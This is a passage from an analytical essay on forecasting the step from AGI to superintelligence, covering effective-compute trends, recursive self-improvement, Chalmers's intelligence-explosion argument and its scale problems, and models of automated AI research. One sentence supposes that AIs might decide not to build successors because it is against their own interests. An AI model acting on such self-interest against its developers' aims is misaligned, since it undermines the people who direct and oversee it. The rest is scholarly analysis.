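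Their conclusion is reasonable, but the large gap between the two descriptions supports it better than the continuum does. People can disagree about whether a system matches the median human without disagreeing about whether it outperforms an entire research field. The starting point, AGI, is certainly in dispute. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Their claims make it harder to say how long the step from AGI to ASI will take, but they don't change what counts as ASI.

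Games offer some further support. Yudkowsky and Soares note that computers did not reach human level at chess on any exact day, and that they were already past it by the time they could crush the world champion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes an even faster change in Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general AI passes human level that quickly, the exact position of human level hardly matters. But skill at Go lies on a single scale, whereas a general system passes human level at different times in different tasks.

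The DeepMind team know that a single scale is an idealisation, since agents with similar scores can have quite different strengths. These differences affect when an ASI arrives, because the definition requires superiority in virtually all domains. A system that is superb at some tasks and poor at others becomes an ASI only when it catches up in the important domains where it is weakest, even if its average score rose steeply long before.

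There is also no proof that an ASI, as they describe it, would have a much higher Legg-Hutter score than an AGI, though it probably would. Genewein's November essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026) again starts from the continuum, and describes the study of AI beyond AGI as shifting from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

### Effective compute

The most empirical part of the DeepMind analysis is an estimate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms reach the same result with about a third of the computing power. Because the effects multiply, effective compute grows by a factor of

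1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

a year, which they round down to 10 to be conservative.

The hardware trend has lasted six decades and the spending trend about one. The algorithmic factor of 3 comes from the computing power that it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Studies of language models found similar or higher rates, and a more recent estimate for modern AI is about 6. Small differences become enormous over a decade:

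| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind estimate | 10 | 10 billion |
| Same factors without rounding | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Algorithmic factor of 6 | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
| No growth in hardware spending (4.5, rounded down) | 4 | 1 million |

This calculation doesn't need a definition of general intelligence, but it needs a test, because "the same result" means the same result on a particular task, such as recognising images. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing power on that task might save more or less on others.

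One of their forecasts depends only on these trends. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of 4 a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Tasks that AI can do today only at great expense would become cheap commodities, which Genewein and colleagues call cognitive industrialisation. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, although demand for larger and more expensive models might offset some of the savings. The argument compares the cost of the same task at different times, so it does not depend on what intelligence is.

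Predicting intelligence from compute is harder. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, capability rises by one step a year. If capability is proportional to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between.

Both "one step" and "tenfold" need a scale, which the coarse description of ASI doesn't supply. The formal measure can't supply one either, as it stands. The DeepMind team think of progress as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, but that score can never exceed 1, so any long exponential growth must be in some other quantity. They also describe progress as doing new tasks or doing old ones with fewer resources. Either could grow for far longer, but a forecaster would have to choose one and measure it.

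### Scaling up

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute, and letting them compute for longer when they answer. As developers increased these inputs, performance improved along fairly regular curves. Genewein and colleagues regard scaling as the only one of the four routes with a historical record to extrapolate from.

The theoretical argument for this route treats intelligence as search. Learning is a search for the hypothesis that best fits the data, and planning is a search through possible futures, so more compute allows more search and better decisions. The formal measure matters most for this route, because the algorithms that approximate AIXI suggest that compute could in principle take AI to superintelligence.

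In practice, brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems. Chess engines play so well because they ignore most of the possible moves. Such shortcuts build in assumptions about the world, which make a system efficient but can also limit how general it can become, however much compute it gets. The main uncertainty is how much capability each increase in scale will bring. Good training text may also run out later this decade, though AI-generated data and simulations could help.

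Genewein and colleagues then give a second argument for scaling that doesn't depend on making any model more intelligent. If models stalled at human level while compute kept growing, companies could run millions or billions of AGIs, each orders of magnitude faster than today's models. They cite an estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. They find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI, so they suggest that the central question may be how long scaling can continue rather than whether it would be sufficient.

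The second argument relies on the coarse description because copying an AGI or speeding it up does not raise its score on the formal measure. A population of copies is superintelligent only if the definition counts it as one system and the copies work well together.

### A new paradigm

Today's paradigm is to train a large neural network to predict human-generated data and then fine-tune it. A paradigm shift would replace some of this with a completely new architecture or training method. Genewein and colleagues mention artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, analogue hardware, and models that learn by trial and error from the start. Such changes might save a lot of data or energy, or remove a limitation that more compute can't overcome. Genewein and colleagues expect such a shift when current methods reach their limits.

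The breakthrough route is almost entirely uncertain, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough in detail would already have achieved much of it. Pethokoukis remarks that counting on big breakthroughs isn't much of a strategy. A coarse description of ASI is enough to say where this route leads, and the theory of AIXI adds only an upper limit.

What the second route includes depends on what counts as a "paradigm shift". Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify continual learning, better memory and much longer context as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because a large research community is already working on them. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has said that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and Pethokoukis quotes him giving much the same list. If these advances count as breakthroughs, the second route is already the focus of a great deal of research,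 but if they are evolutions, it contains only what nobody has thought of yet.

The definition of AGI also affects whether an advance counts as a step towards AGI or beyond it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, so they treat continual learning as one of the advances needed to reach it. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI is already here, continual learning would be a step from AGI towards ASI.

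### Groups of agents

AI agents could divide up a problem as the staff of a research institute do, and a group of specialists might solve problems that no single agent could. Genewein and colleagues think that such groups would have big advantages over human organisations. Operators could copy a trained agent along with its memory, and could multiply the number of agents by twenty within hours by taking computers off other work. An AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. Central planners might direct the group, or the agents might trade services with one another in a market.

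The main uncertainty is how a group's abilities grow with its size. Human teams benefit from the diversity of their members, but a million copies of one model may have little diversity. In current AI groups, the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. Larger groups also spend more of their effort on coordination.

The type of task matters because some steps can't be done in parallel. Suppose a project takes ten years, including one year of steps that have to happen in order. A million agents working at human speed could share out the other nine years, but they would still need a little over a year in total, which is not quite ten times faster. If the ordered steps take two years, the project would be less than five times faster. Such a group could produce better work than any human organisation and still fall short of the tenfold speed that Genewein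 and colleagues suggest for an ASI, unless each agent also thinks faster.

The DeepMind analysis of the multi-agent route depends almost entirely on the coarse description. The formal measure can in principle rate a group as a single agent, but it doesn't predict how well the members will cooperate. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws" to show how performance changes as groups grow. Researchers could develop these from experiments on particular tasks without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

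### Recursive self-improvement

On the fourth route, AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen, named after the ways humans became more capable. In genetic improvement, AI designs better code, training methods and chips for its successors. In memetic improvement, AI produces papers, tools and data that later systems can learn from or look up. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, while its basic design stayed the same. In cooperative improvement, a group saves resources by specialising and reinvests them in growing and specialising further. Genewein and colleagues point out that even with every relevant textbook, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he'd had to farm or hunt for his food.

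This route has no historical precedent to forecast from. The loop might stall, or it might produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, as in Solomonoff's ever faster doublings. In real systems, something usually slows such growth long before it becomes infinite. Experiments and chip factories take time even if the researchers think very quickly. Developers would also need reliable ways to evaluate systems that are better than people, and nobody has worked out how to do that for general abilities.

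Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after a little more than a year. They acknowledge that this is somewhat generous, because the tenfold figure includes growth in hardware spending. At fourfold annual growth, it would take about two years.

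In arguing that AGI would start this loop, they say that even AGIs no better than humans at AI research could make a big difference, because there would be so many of them and they would be so fast. But they define AGI by the median human, who can't do AI research at all. The argument requires a system that matches professional researchers in this one field. Such a system may well exist by the time AGI arrives, since the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, but that follows from the unevenness of AI's abilities rather than from the definition of AGI. It could also exist before AGI, in which case the loop would start earlier.

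Recursive self-improvement looks further advanced under a broad definition than under a narrow one. Genewein and colleagues include AI that helps to write research code or improve training data, and by that standard it has already begun. Fully autonomous self-improvement, which they think could bring the most dramatic gains, is a much stricter condition.

### Counting a collective as one superintelligence

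Genewein and colleagues let a collective count as one ASI so that they don't have to define where an individual ends and a collective begins. To compensate, they measure ASI against large groups of experts instead of individual experts. That seems fair, since it compares groups with groups. It also fits how companies use AI today, running very many copies of one model at once.

The decision strongly affects their forecast. They think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, partly because collectives could keep improving even if individual models stopped. With low confidence, they expect AI either to plateau before AGI or to move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, and they say ASI within the next decade or two is hard to dismiss. If only a single mind could count as an ASI, a stall in individual models would block the third route and the second argument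 for scaling.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI itself may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, there might never be a single AGI for a company to copy, and coordination would be part of reaching AGI as well as a route beyond it.

Even if a collective can count as one system, it still has to meet the rest of the DeepMind definition, which requires outperforming a large group of experts at virtually everything. A million agents of median ability aren't obviously better at theoretical physics than 20,000 physicists. The agents would need expert skills, or some way of combining ordinary skills into expert ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of agents would excel at most research tasks or only at a fairly narrow set. In their conclusion they expect large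 groups of AGIs to be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", which is weaker than what the definition requires.

The difficulty is clearest in their discussion of the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, it might keep each AI at the level of AGI, but they suggest that a large enough group could still become a "collective ASI".

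A few paragraphs later, they write that "true ASI" would have to discover new concepts from raw data. Human research fields occasionally form new concepts, so a collective that couldn't do this would qualify as an ASI only if forming new concepts were one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" permits. That would be a strange exception, because an ASI is supposed to outperform whole research fields.

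## Arguing for an intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence

Forecasters can't use the Legg-Hutter score to measure growth in intelligence, because nobody can compute it for a real system, and a coarse description doesn't give them a usable measure either. In "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 paper, Chalmers tried to argue for an intelligence explosion without relying on either. He wrote it for readers who doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, or who accept the idea for humans but not for machines.

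In Good's argument, intelligence is both the ability that lets machines build better machines and the ability whose growth people care about. Chalmers splits these roles between two narrower abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that its growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have it. H is an ability that matters to us and that rises if G rises far enough. His example is programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each better programmer can write one better still, then programming ability should explode. If reasoning ability rises with programming ability, it should explode too.

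### Parameters and tracking

In this argument, a parameter is a rule that assigns every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if a higher number always goes with more of that capacity. Chalmers says one could also require the size of the number to match the degree of the capacity.

One parameter can track another in two ways. G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b,

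H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

So a system with 10% more G has at least 10% more H. Loose tracking is much weaker, requiring only that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. Doubling G might then add very little H, as long as enough doublings eventually reach any given level of H.

G′ (pronounced "G prime") is the capacity to create systems with G. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x could create. If a programmer has a G of 100 and could create systems with a G of at most 110, the programmer's G′ is 110.

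G is self-amplifying, starting from x, if two conditions hold. First, G′(x) must be greater than G(x), so that x can create something better than itself. Second, G must strictly track G′ in all the systems downstream from x (its creations, their creations, and so on) as long as G keeps rising.

The second condition is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. He first states the thesis for intelligence, as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, also identifies this thesis as the assumption behind Chalmers's proof.

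### From one better programmer to an explosion

The argument's two premises are that G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, and that G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from humans. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with far more G and H than humans have. A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create other systems, such as a war or a decision not to use it.

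Suppose that human programmers score 100 and can create a first AI that scores 110. Their G′ is therefore at least 110. The AI has 1.1 times as much G as the humans, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.1 times as much G′, which is 121. It can create a second AI that scores 121. The second AI has 1.1 times as much G as the first, so it can create a third that scores 133.1, and so on. After n generations the score is at least

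100 × 1.1ⁿ

which eventually passes any number. Since G loosely tracks H, H eventually passes any level too.

If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase in G, a chain that improves by 10% a generation gets there in 49 generations (1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ about 107). Chalmers also considers a case in which a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. The size of the first improvement makes a large difference:

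| Gain in G per generation | Generations to a hundredfold gain | Generations to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 695 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

The result changes completely if the gains shrink. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

So the programmers improve forever but never get more than about 21% better than humans. Strict tracking fails at the first step, because the first AI has 10% more G than humans but only 5% more G′. Gains can also shrink without leading to a ceiling. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), G has no upper limit. But a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations, which is too many for the result to be useful in forecasting.

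Chalmers weakens his premises in several ways. G has to amplify itself only for as many generations as the target requires. The tracking has to hold for only one type of AI system, provided that each member of the type can create a better member.

If each generation took a year, though, the 49 generations would take about half a century. Chalmers's argument that the explosion would be fast relies on a further premise, that AIs will run on much faster hardware than brains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows how much depends on this "generation time". If generation times keep halving, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, even a small fixed gain per generation will carry capability to infinity in a finite time. If the second generation instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time has no limit, so capability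 stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Three ways to avoid an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. This classification is probably the most useful part of his analysis for judging a forecast, since sceptics have to say which obstacle they expect and defenders have to say why it won't arise.

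A structural obstacle means that no interesting ability amplifies itself. This could be because humans are already near the limit of what is possible, because they cannot build anything better than themselves, or because returns diminish, as in the 21% example. Chalmers finds the first possibility unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but finds proportionality somewhat plausible because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

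The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through a long chain of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" avoids that problem, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

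These are good objections to the evidence for proportionality. Thorstad's evidence against it comes mostly from other fields, where good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. He also warns against extending a curve because it has been steep so far. A model from 1960, for example, implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

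*The Singularity May Never Be Near* makes the related point that ability at a task is different from the ability to improve at it. In 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and objects, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning's own algorithms. That example is now out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has designed a faster method of matrix multiplication, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Those cases show that G′ can rise with G, but not that it rises in proportion.

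In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers retells a parody that illustrates the same difficulty, offered by an audience member at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect such an explosion. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Chalmers suggests that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects, but he thinks the comparison deserves thought.

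With a correlation obstacle, G explodes but the other capacities we care about improve little. For example, machines might become astonishing programmers without getting much better at solving scientific or social problems. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers points out that this needn't hold for machines. Researchers can now test it across AI models. Chalmers also weakens the requirement, since G only has to correlate with the capacity to *create* systems with H. A brilliant designer might be able to design happy systems without being happy, for instance.

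*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accepts that the argument doesn't need a truly general capacity called intelligence. It treats the relationship between intelligence and power as more important, because an extremely clever system might still be unable to do much in the real world, which is a correlation obstacle with power as H.

Manifestation obstacles arise when systems could create better successors but don't, and these obstacles don't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. A disaster or a shortage of energy or money might prevent the systems from creating successors. People might not want to build such systems, or might stop others from building them, and the AIs themselves might decide that successors are against their interests. Chalmers thinks these motives are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.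 When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent one, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### The same machines on different scales

Intelligence no longer appears in the argument, but strict tracking still compares ratios, which are meaningful only on a suitable scale. One rope can be twice as long as another whatever the unit, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

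Suppose G doubles every generation, starting at 1 for humans. The table below shows the same systems on two other scales. One is logarithmic, with 1 added because parameters must be positive. The other maps all values of G into the range between 0 and 1.

| System | G | 1 + log₂ G | G / (1 + G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Second AI | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Third AI | 8 | 4 | 0.89 |
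| Seventh AI | 128 | 8 | 0.99 |

All three scales rank the systems in the same order, so all three measure the same capacity under the basic definition. On the first scale, G is self-amplifying, and the seventh AI is the first to be more than a hundred times as good as humans. On the logarithmic scale, the first AI scores twice as high as humans, but the best system it can create (3) is only one and a half times as good as the best that humans can create (2), so strict tracking fails. The seventh AI is only eight times as good as humans on this scale. On the bounded scale, nothing can be twice as good as a human, because humans score 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

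Rescaling can also make a chain of systems with shrinking gains appear to accelerate, much as Hutter's second scale turned steady progress in chess into a "singularity". Suppose the scores are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2. If we replace each score s with 1/(2 − s), the same systems score 1, 2, 4, 8, and their programming ability now counts as self-amplifying. We can do this to almost any chain of ever-better systems. Without some independent reason to prefer one scale, calling an ability self-amplifying means little more than that each system can create a better one.

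Chalmers saw this problem in the original version of his argument, which was about intelligence. He wrote that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore considered only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. But he devised the version with G and H for people who don't trust those intuitions. They would have to restrict measures of G in a similar way and require, rather than leave optional, that the size of the number match the degree of the capacity.

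Even in chess, where results are easy to count, the choice of scale isn't obvious. Ord explains that a player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If successive programs have ratings of 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200, their ratings rise by 400 points each time, while their odds against any fixed opponent grow tenfold. People could reasonably describe this progress as either linear or exponential.

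Hutter distinguishes "real" intelligence, what we would intuitively regard as intelligence, from "numerical" intelligence, such as an IQ score. Rescaling the measure changes the growth of numerical intelligence but not of real intelligence.

Some conclusions stay the same when we change the scale of measurement. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, so does the other. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which of the two we use.

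A quantity can go to infinity even when it is derived from a bounded measure, such as a success rate. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes could go to infinity, but only because the success rate was approaching 100%. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first equations went to infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates. An infinite value of G might likewise mean only perfect performance on a fairly narrow set of tasks.

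### Using H to fix the endpoint

The scale of G matters less if the forecast is about H. Suppose H is the number of steps in the longest proof a system can find in a day. Humans manage 10 steps, and each doubling of G adds another 10. Reaching a target of 1,000 steps therefore requires 99 doublings. If G rises by 10% a generation, the 720th generation reaches the target. Putting G on a logarithmic scale makes its growth look much slower, but the 720th system still finds the same proof. Anyone can check this without deciding how to scale programming ability.

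This example also shows that we can infer little about timing from loose tracking. If G grows 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase in H takes 73 generations if it needs a thousandfold increase in G, and 720 if each doubling of G adds only 10 steps, yet both cases satisfy the premise. To forecast timing, a forecaster has to estimate how H depends on G, not just that H eventually rises.

H repairs the argument's conclusion better than its premises. We expected a 720th system at all, or one that good, because G was supposed to keep growing in proportion. If G instead grows by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the longest proof never reaches 13 steps. If we know only that each system is better than the last, we can't tell whether the gains stay proportional or shrink like this.

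A forecaster could avoid the scale by listing a finite series of levels between humans and the target. The levels might be particular programs that nobody can write today, in order of difficulty. If a system at each level can build a system at the next, the chain reaches the target, and the gains can't dwindle to nothing along the way. This argument needs only an ordering of the levels, but the forecaster has to give a reason for every step, including steps far above anything that exists, whereas the proportionality thesis was supposed to cover them all at once. Chalmers moves partway toward this approach when he restricts the thesis to a limited number of generations.

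The conclusion also depends on which ability we choose as H. An explosion in proof-finding alone wouldn't amount to superintelligence. G would have to raise many abilities, and someone would have to decide which ones. The argument doesn't need a single number for general intelligence, but a forecast of superintelligence still needs a rough description of how broad the system's abilities must be.

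### Which quantity is supposed to explode

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three claims: that it concerns a particular quantity, that growth in this quantity will accelerate, and that the growth will lead to a fundamental break in human history. He attacks the version in which the quantity is general intelligence. He accepts for the sake of argument that this concept makes sense, and acknowledges in a note that Chalmers may be able to do without it. He therefore concentrates on the growth claim.

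That claim also needs clarifying, because steady exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. A rise from 2 to 4 is twice as large as a rise from 1 to 2, but both are doublings. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion again face the question of what quantity is growing when they make very large claims. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to say what notion of intelligence makes it true. They should also explain why intelligence in that sense would bring proportionate increases in the ability to design AI, and why a system with a thousand times more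 of it would be so powerful. If they say instead that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, an exponential rise in intelligence requires a faster-than-exponential rise in computing power.

This is a fair demand to make of any argument of this kind. If a notion of intelligence is so loose that intelligence can be said to have grown 33-million-fold, it may be too loose to support the proportionality thesis.

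Thorstad's own evidence also depends on the choice of scale. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating. As Ord points out, a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so these two cases don't show that progress was slow by every measure. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure for chess. But they don't meet his other demand, because a program with ten times better odds of winning may be no better at designing chess programs.

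### What the defenders answer

Chalmers dealt with earlier forms of these objections in 2012, when he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. This answer works well for H, which is meant to name an outcome that matters, but it doesn't show that the measure has meaningful ratios, as G requires.

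The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out by definition, since it requires every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but the argument then depends on the premise that each system can produce a successor that much better. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue. He said the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

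Chalmers also has a fallback argument that needs no scale of intelligence. Even if AI were close to the limits of good design, speed and numbers might be enough. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. We can measure that advantage with a clock, but it would be a speed explosion, and under the assumptions of his original paper an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

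More recent defenders have largely switched to a quantity other than intelligence. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to recent sceptics, including Thorstad. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of this hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They support the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence about growth in machine learning.

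By default, the paper's model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. Unlike amounts of intelligence, numbers of researchers have meaningful ratios, since 2,000 researchers are twice as many as 1,000. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic questioned whether twice as many researchers are twice as good. The critic argued that five copies of a chatbot don't produce research ideas five times better, and that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that the first few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that.

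Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, goes further. He uses a "technology level" that has no natural units, and relies on ratios of returns that can be estimated without them. Such measurable quantities largely meet Thorstad's demand for clarity. Ord objects that a model of rising computational efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet used one to model an explosion of intelligence. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even a system with unlimited effective compute might remain worse than people at tasks where quality is hard to check automatically, which would be a correlation obstacle.

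## Forecasting from AI research automation and other measured quantities

Chalmers's argument about self-amplifying capacities needs a scale for abilities such as programming, and it isn't obvious which scale to use. Many forecasters avoid this problem by tracking a measurable proxy for intelligence.

An early way to avoid formally defining general intelligence was to define advanced AI by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition includes a collection of narrow systems if it changes the world enough, but excludes a brilliant system that is never used.

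Such a transition is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. In 2020, Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to date it by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model and when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. She relied heavily on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Her endpoint wasn't defined in terms of intelligence, but she still assumed that a network that computes about as much as a brain could learn to do about as much as a brain does.

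### Returns to AI research

More recent forecasts focus on recursive self-improvement. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a widely used argument about it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider AI systems that can handle the entire development cycle, from posing research questions to testing and refining new models. Better software would then increase the amount of research being done. For example, if a new method let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, research effort would double.

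Good ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last. A number called r measures the balance between the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. If r = 1.2, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/1.2, or about 0.83, doublings of the research total. The total has to grow by a factor of

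2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78

so each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers, so it takes only 1.78/2 ≈ 0.89 times as long. If r = 0.8, the factor is 2^(1/0.8) ≈ 2.38, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling (months) | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
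| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 1.9 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. This calculation doesn't require a measure of intelligence, and neither does DeepMind's estimate of how fast a fixed workload gets cheaper.

The best evidence on r is limited. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

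That result also depends on how fast progress is when full automation arrives. If the first doubling took 12 months, a tenfold speed-up would take more than eight years at r = 1.2 and a little over three years at r = 1.9. A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half would require a first doubling of about two months at r = 1.2, or between five and six months at r = 1.9. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treat the initial speed-up as a separate parameter. They also include the distance to the limits of software, since r can't stay above 1 once there is little left to improve.

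### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses this objection using σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. For example, suppose labour L and experimental compute E both start at 1, and research output is

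2 / (1/L + 1/E)

which corresponds to σ = 0.5. With ten times as much labour and the same compute, output rises to 1.8. With a hundred times as much labour it rises to 1.98, and no amount of labour can bring it above 2. The same thing happens whenever σ is below 1: output approaches a ceiling. A software-only explosion would then require conditions so favourable that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without any help from AI. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion at least looks possible.

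Nobody knows which case applies. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and AI might help them learn more. Training time could also be a constraint, because a run can take three months or more.

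This dispute is easier to settle than one about the nature of intelligence, because people who disagree about σ agree on what data they need, such as how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### More researchers or better ones

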